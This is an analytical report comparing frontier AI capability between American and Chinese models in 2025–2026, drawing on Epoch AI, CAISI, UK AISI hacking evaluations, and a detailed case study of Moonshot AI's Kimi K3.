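A rough check using CAISI's percentages shows that the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 depends on how the tests are weighted. If each domain counts equally, as CAISI chose, V4 Pro's average score is 20 points below GPT-5.5's. If each of the nine tests counts equally, it is 14 points below. Without the cyber and abstract-reasoning tests, the gap is nine points. A plain average is cruder than CAISI's method, but CAISI's fitted score would probably shift in the same direction.

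The order of the models is much more certain than the size of the gap. No weighting of the nine tests could put V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.5, because V4 Pro didn't beat it on any of them. V4 Pro did beat Claude Opus 4.6 on some mathematics and science tests, but those two domains would need about 90 percent of the total weight for V4 Pro's average to match Opus 4.6's.

A domain's official weight can also differ from its real influence. Mathematics has a fifth of the weight in CAISI's score, but the contests are too close to saturation to separate V4 Pro from GPT-5.5 by much. Similarly, the benchmarks that best distinguish between models affect ECI scores the most, although nobody assigns the weights by hand.

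According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, while CAISI gives them a fifth of the weight. Weakness at hacking would therefore lower a Chinese model's CAISI score substantially but barely affect its ECI score. To measure hacking ability, Epoch AI had to build a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional benchmarks.

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates a model's capability from the tests in one subject. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but worse elsewhere. These scores are useful for finding a model's strengths, but they can't show whether AI is progressing faster in one subject than in another,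 because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Dividing a gap in mathematics scores by 14 points a year would therefore give a doubtful estimate of the gap in months.

Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. They used one because it was the simplest approach and they wanted to see whether it would give sensible results, which it mostly did. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for about 81 percent of the variation in scores. The errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates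 on code and Google on other things.

Both of those companies are American, so differences like these aren't unique to China. But they affect comparisons between countries, because an index can favour whichever side has concentrated on the abilities it tests. V4 Pro, for example, would score higher on an index with many mathematics tests. The best argument for using a single score is that abilities tend to go together, so a model that is much better at one kind of task is usually better at most others. This argument is strong for large gaps, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but weaker for two models a few points apart, where the mix of tests can determine which one scores higher.

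Any advantage a model gains by training for public tests also raises its score on the index. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for these tests more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open and closed models would be larger than the measured one.

Scores can change even after both models have come out. In the data for Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points and Kimi K2.6 had 151.6, a gap of 7.8 points. In the data Epoch AI used in September, the same models had 161.7 and 151.0, a gap of 10.7. New benchmark results, and perhaps changes to the method, widened the gap by about three points. At 14 points a year, that adds two and a half months to the American lead.

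## Comparing independent estimates of the gap between the United States and China

Published estimates of the American lead look inconsistent, partly because they measure different things. Some compare the United States with China, while others compare closed models with open-weight models from any country. Some cover general ability, and others cover only hacking.

Several of the estimates date from the second half of 2026. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking skills, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered both hacking and general ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a September estimate from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. In October, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry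 gave a newer figure for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder reports another hacking estimate, from Lyptus Research.

| Date | Source | Compares | Models | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | Countries | Best American and Chinese model on each day | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Mar 2026 | Stanford | Countries | Highest-rated model from each | Votes on Arena | 2.7% |
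| Apr 2026 | CAISI | Countries | DeepSeek V4 Pro, level with GPT-5 | Five subjects | 8 months |
| Jan to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed | Best of each on each day | Many benchmarks | 4 months, 8 index points |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research | Open and closed | Trends for each group | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in 2025) |
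| July 2026 | CAISI | Countries | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | Four subjects | 6 months |
| Sept 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed | Trends for each group | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Oct 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Countries | Models ranked by LiveBench | LiveBench | About 3% (15% earlier in 2026) |
| Oct 2026 | Barry | Open and closed | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Late Nov 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Countries | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 18 points (65 against 47) |

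Journalists often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between Chinese and American ones, because the best open models of 2026 were Chinese. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Chinese models lag American ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. These figures are Håvard Tveit Ihle's estimates, which compared open models with closed ones. Substituting one gap for the other makes little difference as long as China's best models are open.

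### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI calculated its seven-month average gap between the two countries by matching dates for each day, with a tolerance of one point. It left out the first model from each country, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because they were probably not at the true frontier.

This average describes 2023–2025 better than late 2026. It includes the 14 months before a Chinese model beat GPT-4, and it obscures how much the gap changed during 2025. In July, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came within about two points of the best American model, Grok 4. By December, the best Chinese score had hardly changed, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raised the best American score to 154, widening the gap to almost nine points. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was about eight months.

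Even that figure is uncertain. The highest-scoring Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, had 145.3 points, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes o3's score of 146.8. If Qwen3-Max was really as good as o3, it was also within a point of Grok 4. The lag would then start at GPT-5's release in August and be a little over four months.

For 2026, Epoch AI's newer comparison covers only the gap between open and closed models. That gap averaged eight points from January to May, against about seven in the earlier comparison, a difference too small to count as a change. For the United States and China, scaling01 estimated a gap of about five months for Kimi K3 in July, which suggests that China had recovered some of the ground it lost in late 2025. The gap on this index has therefore moved up and down since the start of 2025 without a clear trend.

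### CAISI's repeated tests

CAISI has tested a series of leading Chinese models, using some of the same benchmarks each time. In September 2025 it evaluated DeepSeek's V3.1 and two versions of R1. In November it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than V3.1 and still behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at hacking and software work. The next table shows the lead, in percentage points, of the best released American model in each evaluation. A minus sign means the Chinese model was ahead.

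| Test | DeepSeek V3.1, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Apr 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 5.6 | −1.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 7.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 11.9 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 11.8 |

The lead nearly disappeared in mathematics, but by 2026 the leading models were answering almost every question in these contests correctly. In the mathematics tests, CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and the model's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

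On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was as far behind the best American model as V3.1 had been ten months earlier. Measured in odds, the American lead had grown from a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. The benchmark's faulty tasks make that increase doubtful, but there is no sign of China catching up on this benchmark.

CAISI's private software test, PortBench, doesn't go back to 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on it, about the same as V4 Pro's 44, while GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

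China does better on CAISI's combined score. That score put GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier, whereas V4 Pro had been eight months behind in April. The two sets of tests differ slightly, because CAISI added a hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, that it hadn't run on V4 Pro. The timing of releases could also explain a two-month change between two models. CAISI's evidence therefore points to a somewhat shorter lag overall by July, with no progress on the software test that developers are least able to train for.

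### Hacking

UK AISI's study is the most detailed of the comparisons between open and closed models. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out. The main test has 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

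GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI got the same matches when it used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, so the smaller token limit doesn't seem to explain the result.

The second test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has no active defenders. UK AISI estimates that a complete attack, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that hadn't been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 on both tests but understates V4 Pro's lag on the simulated network. UK AISI considers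 the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell from them whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

Both tests gave the models equal numbers of tokens, regardless of price. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker or defender with a fixed budget could make more attempts with the open models, especially V4 Pro.

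UK AISI says the gap has narrowed because it found lags of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. Those figures come from internal tests that the study describes in little detail. Other evidence supports a short lag in the summer of 2026. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking skills to Opus 4.6, but the two institutes work together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Before GLM-5.2 came out, UK AISI official Andrew Strait suggested a lag of five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months is in the same range.

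In September, CAISI judged Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 the best open model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The higher figure suggests that the narrowing since 2025 had stopped, but it doesn't prove that the gap had begun to widen, because UK AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

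Measuring the gap in months can also miss a sudden American advance. UK AISI counts Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from February, so its lag was four months regardless of the size of the April jump. The jump does show in scores on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview got 57 percent and GLM-5.2 got 21. If open models need another year to reach Mythos Preview's level, the lag will keep growing until they do. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether they will match that jump as quickly as earlier ones.

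### Length of task

Mozilla fitted separate trends to METR's results for open and closed models. Open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months in reaching tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours.

The two trends have different slopes. The length of task doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the open models are catching up. How soon they would draw level follows from three steps:

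1. At the closed models' pace, a lag of 4.4 months equals 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings.
2. Each month, the open models gain (1 ÷ 3.9) − (1 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 0.075 doublings on the closed ones.
3. They would therefore draw level after 0.8 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 11 months.

That forecast is much less reliable than the estimate of the lag. A small error in either slope would change the date greatly, and one strong American release could change the slope. Mozilla itself writes in a caption in its report that "the gap resets every release cycle".

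Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's figure agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of four months. But Epoch AI's estimate depends on a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up, and a stricter rule gives six months.

The 4.4-month figure also applies only to models that customers reach through an online service. Many of the best open models need far more computing power than most companies own. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server was ten points below the top, and the best one for a single graphics chip was 23 points below. A company running a model on its own machines is therefore further behind than that figure suggests.

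### Votes and LiveBench

The two percentages in the first table are the narrowest estimates of the gap. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", and China Daily adds that, according to the index, models from the two countries had traded the top ranking several times since early 2025. No Chinese model has ever led Epoch AI's index, but the two findings are compatible because Stanford's comparison uses votes on Arena, which measure preferences. By this measure, the two countries have been close since early 2025, so the 2.7 percent gap in March was not a new development.

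Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate has changed much more, falling from 9 percent in May to about 3 percent in October. Its analysts attributed the drop first to GLM-5.2, which topped a ranking for coding by AI agents, and later to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September.

Neither the news site ChinaTechNews.com nor China Daily explains how the analysts turn LiveBench's results into a percentage. The analysts could be comparing each country's best model or an average of several, and they could be weighting the subjects in different ways. Outsiders can't reproduce the figure without those details, but they can still accept that Chinese models rose in LiveBench's ranking during 2026, because the ranking is public.

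The percentage gap depends heavily on which tests are used. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same estimate, also compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 on two kinds of programming. On long projects, GLM-5.2 scored 13 points and Opus 4.8 scored 26, a gap of 50 percent. On command-line tasks, they scored 81 and 85, a gap of 5 percent. An index with more command-line tasks would show a much smaller gap between China and the United States.

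China Daily's article on the October figure quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. He gives no method for either figure. Two to three years is well above the 14 months that Epoch AI recorded as the largest lag since 2023, and two to three months is below every estimate given in months in the first table. Together, his figures imply much faster progress by China than the measurements do.

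### The contradiction of autumn 2026

In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap was the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Artificial Analysis had the best American model 18 points ahead. Most of this disagreement comes from the tests rather than from American companies pulling away in between, because the two sources already disagreed in September. Artificial Analysis then had Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points and Kimi K3 at 44, a gap of 17 percent of the leader's score.

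Artificial Analysis's figures are hard to compare over time because it changed its tests. In July, Kimi K3 was three points behind Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives August scores of 60 for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and 63 for Claude Opus 5, so the gap was still three points. In September, a new version of the index lowered Kimi K3's score from 60 to 44, although the model was the same.

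The gap grew by 15 points between August and late November. The first six points appeared with the new version of the index, but Fable 5.1 had also replaced Opus 5 as the American model in the comparison, so part of that increase may reflect a better model. The other nine points came later, as the leading American score rose from 53 to 65 and the Chinese one from 44 to 47. This later increase looks more like real progress by American developers. However, Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that the method had changed "over recent weeks". If it meant a further change after September, that change could also account for some of the nine points.

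The September increase is informative, even though it isn't evidence that American models suddenly improved. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did worse on some of the added benchmarks, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. If that weakness matters to users, the three-point gap in the summer was too small because the old index didn't measure it.

Training for the old tests may also have contributed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that a high score on this index directly affects some companies' share prices, and that many developers buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Gains from such data could disappear when the tests change. But Interconnects describes the practice as standard across the industry, so it explains the larger drop for Chinese models only if Chinese developers had done more of it.

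Keeping the same tests for years wouldn't solve the problem. SemiAnalysis calls it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular period. Once a test is saturated, followers seem to have caught up. An evaluator who changes tests can avoid this by running older models on the new tests and publishing both series of results.

Tom's Hardware put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, but this seems to be Barry's result for hacking, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese developers have lost access to rented chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies have improved their defences against distillation. Both could plausibly slow Chinese progress, but the article gives no calculation for the nine-month figure.

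The lag in months can't be calculated from an 18-point gap either. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points in late November, still below the 53 that Fable 5.1 had in mid-September. If the tests stayed the same between those dates, the Chinese lag was at least ten weeks. It could be much longer, depending on when an American model first passed 47 points on the new version.

Chinese models were probably further behind in late November than in August, at least on the work that Artificial Analysis tests. That judgement rests on one index and a few months of data. Bloomberg Intelligence found a narrowing gap, which holds for the tests it uses, but its October figure predates the newest American models.

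### A developer outside both countries

The same comparison can be made for the French developer Mistral AI. Mistral Medium 3, released on 7 May 2025, scores 134.9 in Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025. The American frontier had passed that level in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini, so Mistral's model was almost eight months behind. DeepSeek-R1 had passed it by January 2025, so Mistral was also at least three and a half months behind China.

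The interval around Mistral Medium 3's score runs from 124.9 to 136.5. At the low end, the model would be slightly weaker than the original GPT-4 and more than two years behind the United States. The estimate that Mistral is eight months behind is therefore much less certain than the same estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Mistral Medium 3 is also closed, so it would not count in a comparison of open and closed models. It was one mid-sized model from the spring of 2025. To say how far behind France was in late 2026, an evaluator would have to test Mistral's best current model and check that no other French company had a better one.

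## A worked case: the claim that Kimi K3 had caught up

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and some commentators immediately concluded that China had caught up. Stated precisely enough to check, the claim is that by mid-July the best released Chinese model was as capable as the best released American ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3, and Sol seven days before. Moonshot also compared K3 with Claude Opus 4.8, which was then 49 days old and had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it. Beating Opus 4.8 would put K3 near the frontier, but K3 would have to match Fable 5 and Sol to have caught up.

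### The first day

Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks in its announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). This table counts the tests on which K3 scored higher than each rival:

| Area | Tests | Ahead of Fable 5 | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | Ahead of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Agent tasks | 12 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
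| All | 35 | 12 | 19 | 30 |

K3 also tied once with Fable 5 and once with Sol, and Sol has no score on one test. scaling01 got the same totals.

Counting wins and losses gives a narrow win as much weight as a heavy loss. Excluding the two tests that use Elo ratings, K3's median win over Fable 5 on the remaining 33 was about one point, and its median loss was about four and a half. Against Sol, its wins were slightly larger than its losses. So on the tests Moonshot chose, K3 was behind Fable 5 and about level with Sol. Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" both models, a weaker claim than many headlines made.

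The choice of tests leaves large gaps. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 are vision or agent tests, and that none covers hacking, long documents or how many tokens a model needs. The tests also include very little mathematics. Moonshot built three of the tests itself, but they don't seem to favour K3, which didn't come first on any of them.

Moonshot ran K3 at its "max" reasoning effort and compared it with Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8 at their own "max" settings. K3 had no lower setting at launch, so its scores at least describe the product customers could use. The harnesses were less consistent. Moonshot ran K3 in its own Kimi Code or in Anthropic's Claude Code, ran Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and copied many of the rivals' scores from other sources.

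Moonshot's notes show that the harness made little difference in at least two cases. K3 scored 67.5 percent on the coding benchmark DeepSWE in Kimi Code and 67.3 in the harness the official ranking uses. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it scored 91.2 percent with software that condensed long conversations and 90.4 without. But Sol also scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, so even a small effect could determine which model came first.

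Two outside rankings also appeared almost immediately. K3 scored 57 points on Artificial Analysis's index and came third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Only Fable 5 beat it on AA-Briefcase, the same organisation's test of office work by AI agents, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). On Arena, voters preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, the building of the part of a website that users see. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with Sol and came above the standard version of Opus 4.8, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports.

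Early estimates of the lag disagreed. K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index, so scaling01's estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 months is just the age of those two models. Comparing the two countries' trend lines gave 2.9 months.

scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The central score gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. At the top of the interval, K3 would have matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was a little over four months old, and at the bottom it would have been about level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 was also 4.5 points behind Fable 5, which is just under four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. All these figures depend partly on scores that Moonshot reported for its own model.

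### After a week: the cyber tests

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability, which Moonshot's table hadn't covered. They used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's software, and The Last Ones, the simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
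| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the top level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was clearly the best open model at these tasks and clearly worse than the American leaders. It reached ExploitBench's top level on none of the 41 tasks, while the leaders reached it on 49 percent, and chance can't explain that difference. A model with a true success rate of 7 percent would still fail all 41 tasks about 5 percent of the time, so K3's true rate could be that high, but it is very unlikely to be close to 49 percent.

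The network results are less precise. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had managed six and seven. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as one against six about 6 percent of the time. The average step reached is more informative, but TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 of 32 is less than half the work.

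UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, whose weights weren't yet public. They placed K3 on their chart of overall hacking ability using only its ExploitBench score, with a wider margin of error than for the other models. They tested the American models without the safeguards that customers get.

The institutes didn't convert the gap into months, but published scores for earlier American models make a rough estimate possible:

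1. ExploitBench gives up to 16 points per task, depending on how far the model gets. K3's 32.2 percent equals about 5.2 points.
2. In tests from May, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.3 points working alone in Codex and 5.5 with occasional hints, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 9.6 and 9.9.
3. K3 was therefore about level with GPT-5.5, which had come out some 12 weeks earlier.

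This estimate assumes that the institutes' percentage is the average share of the 16 points. That seems right, because Mythos Preview's 9.6 points would be 60 percent, close to the 57 percent CAISI had reported for it. The estimate also assumes that the two sets of tests were equally demanding. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) limited each attempt to 300 turns, and GPT-5.5 may have refused requests there that it would have accepted with its safeguards off. If those scores understate GPT-5.5's ability, K3 actually matches an older model and the lag is longer.

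Counting unreleased models also lengthens the lag. Mythos Preview was far above K3's level when Anthropic announced it on 7 April, so an American company had passed that level at least 100 days before K3 came out. GPT-5.5 matched K3 on the average score, but it also reached the top level on one or two of the flaws, depending on the set-up, which K3 never did.

Twelve weeks is therefore close to the minimum lag. *On Kimi K3*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a similar result from a private test called DeepSec, where K3 was about level with GPT-5.5 and a tier below Sol. On the network test, K3's lag was less than eight months. AISI had found that GLM-5.2 got about as far on that test as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2.

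### The next four months

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, with scores up to 23 July, weakened some of the first-day results. K3's largest lead over Fable 5 had been on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, where K3 scored 42 percent and Fable 5 scored 35. The card adds that Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35 percent of those tasks, meaning that it declined the request under its usage policy and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Fable 5's score therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. K3's next-largest lead, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, shrank from 3.7 points to 0.3 when Moonshot replaced Fable 5's score with a higher one.

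Refusals may also explain K3's eight-point lead over Sol on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, one of Moonshot's own tests. Sol refused ten of the 80 tasks. If those refusals counted as zero, Sol averaged about 74 percent on the 70 tasks it attempted, slightly more than K3's 73 percent on all 80. A customer who needs the refused work can fairly count a refusal as a failure, but refusals aren't evidence that Sol is worse at programming.

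The card also helped K3's case by adding 16 benchmarks, many with scores from outside evaluators. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all of them, Sol on 11, and Fable 5 on five of the 12 that included a Fable 5 score. Moonshot still chose which results to show, but the order of the models hardly changed.

In August, K3 came sixth in a ranking by the American company Weights & Biases and Nikkei Digital Governance, part of the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei. UDN's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6* reports that K3 placed above the models from Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It was ninth in software development and eighth in reliability but only 33rd in ethics and 70th in judging whether content was inappropriate. The overall rank mixes ability with safety, so it can't be compared directly with K3's third place on Artificial Analysis.

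Bloomberg Businessweek ran an experiment with the independent evaluator Vals AI in which models built a coffee-shop website. Most models completed the task, so the experiment can't show which is best and is useful mainly for comparing their costs. By El Financiero's figures, K3's site cost about a quarter as much as Fable 5's but nearly three times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna's.

K3's price advantage over Sol was much smaller than the list prices suggest. According to UDN, Moonshot charged about half as much as OpenAI for the same amount of use. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Artificial Analysis's average cost per task was $0.95 for K3, $1.06 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. If K3's tokens cost half as much as Sol's and its tasks cost nine-tenths as much, K3 probably used nearly twice as many tokens per task.

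The Korea Times reported that by mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The fall shows how briefly a model can hold a high rank, but it doesn't refute a claim about July, because most of those newer models didn't exist then. Artificial Analysis also changed the index's tests in September, which may account for part of the fall.

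A later cyber test was more favourable to K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* used CyScenarioBench, a set of long tasks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of the tasks in early 2026, and K3 has now solved some too. That suggests a lag of roughly four to six months, but solving a first task is a minimal standard, and two models that have both met it may still differ widely in ability.

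UK AISI had said it would run K3 through the same hacking tests as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, and Moonshot released them on 27 July. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI seems to have published a fuller evaluation by late November. CAISI had measured the general ability of GLM-5.2, the weaker model that was China's best before K3, so the official evidence about K3 is narrower.

### Weeks or months

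Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that the old gap of six to eight months had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. Artificial Analysis's July index supports this, since the lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months is five to seven weeks. An outside organisation runs the index, and it covers many kinds of useful work, so it supports Fedasiuk's conclusion better than a single Arena ranking would.

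Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He based this partly on K3's unofficial score on Epoch AI's index, which was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Moonshot had also run every benchmark at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol use, and he expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He cited AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that K3 was about eight months behind in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Mowshowitz thought K3 was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training.

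The discount for practical performance is the weakest part of Mowshowitz's estimate, because nobody can check its size. He was writing within days of the release, when Moonshot's servers were overloaded and few people had used K3, and he acknowledged being less certain than usual. Some of the results he collected also count against the discount. K3 came second to Fable 5 on a debating test, came first on a set of legal tasks, and beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on a computational biology test. None of these tests was in Moonshot's first table, so training for the published benchmarks doesn't explain the results well.

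Clark's suspicion of "benchmaxxing" adds little to Mowshowitz's case. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has an interest in that conclusion, and he gives no example of the brittleness he describes and no estimate of the gap. But in the same newsletter he calls K3's scores exceptionally strong and says that Chinese companies are starting to close the gap.

Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, thought K3 was about as good at agentic coding as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. That would put it three and a half to six and a half months behind. He also denied that distillation could explain K3's performance, although that explanation would have suited his employer.

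Fedasiuk and Mowshowitz mostly disagree about which tests best represent general ability. K3's lag seems more likely to be months than weeks. Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each benchmark is, and the cyber tests, which neither that index nor Artificial Analysis's covered much, also showed a lag of around three months or more. K3 also fell further behind on Artificial Analysis's index in September, when the tests changed and a newer American model took the lead. A lag of weeks is still a fair description of K3 on the mix of coding and agent tasks in Artificial Analysis's July index.

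### Verdicts by ability

K3 had caught up in front-end web design by 16 July, at least in the judgement of Arena's voters. Their votes didn't cover the software behind the pages.

K3 was close to the frontier in programming more generally. On public tests, it was about level with Sol and a little behind Fable 5, after allowing for refusals and fallbacks. The evidence on the hardest work is less favourable. K3 completed less than a third as many LoLBench tasks as Opus 5, although Opus 5 came out eight days later and may have been better suited to the harness.

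On office work, K3 was probably a few weeks behind. It came second on AA-Briefcase but was 80 to 92 Elo points below Sol and Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, another of Artificial Analysis's tests of professional tasks. On the usual Elo scale, K3 would win about 37 to 39 percent of direct comparisons with them. Later scores narrowed the gap to 50–61 points.

In vision, K3 matched Sol but not Fable 5, which beat it on eight of Moonshot's 12 tests. Nearly all the evidence on vision comes from Moonshot's table. On VoxelBench, an outside test of visual reasoning, K3 came third, behind Sol and Fable 5.

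K3 had not caught up in mathematics and hard science. Early results on FrontierMath put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 23 percent, against 29 for Fable 5 and 32 for Sol. It did nearly as well as Sol on GPQA Diamond, but all the leading models score above 90 percent there.

K3 was furthest from the frontier in hacking. Its score matched that of a model about three months old, and the true lag could be several months longer. American models had improved so much that spring that even a three-month lag left K3 with less than half the leaders' score on ExploitBench.

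The best estimate is that K3 was four to five months behind the best released American models in general ability, though anything from three to seven months is plausible. The gap was smaller than the one CAISI had found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, but K3 had not caught up.

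## How a model announcement becomes a story about a race

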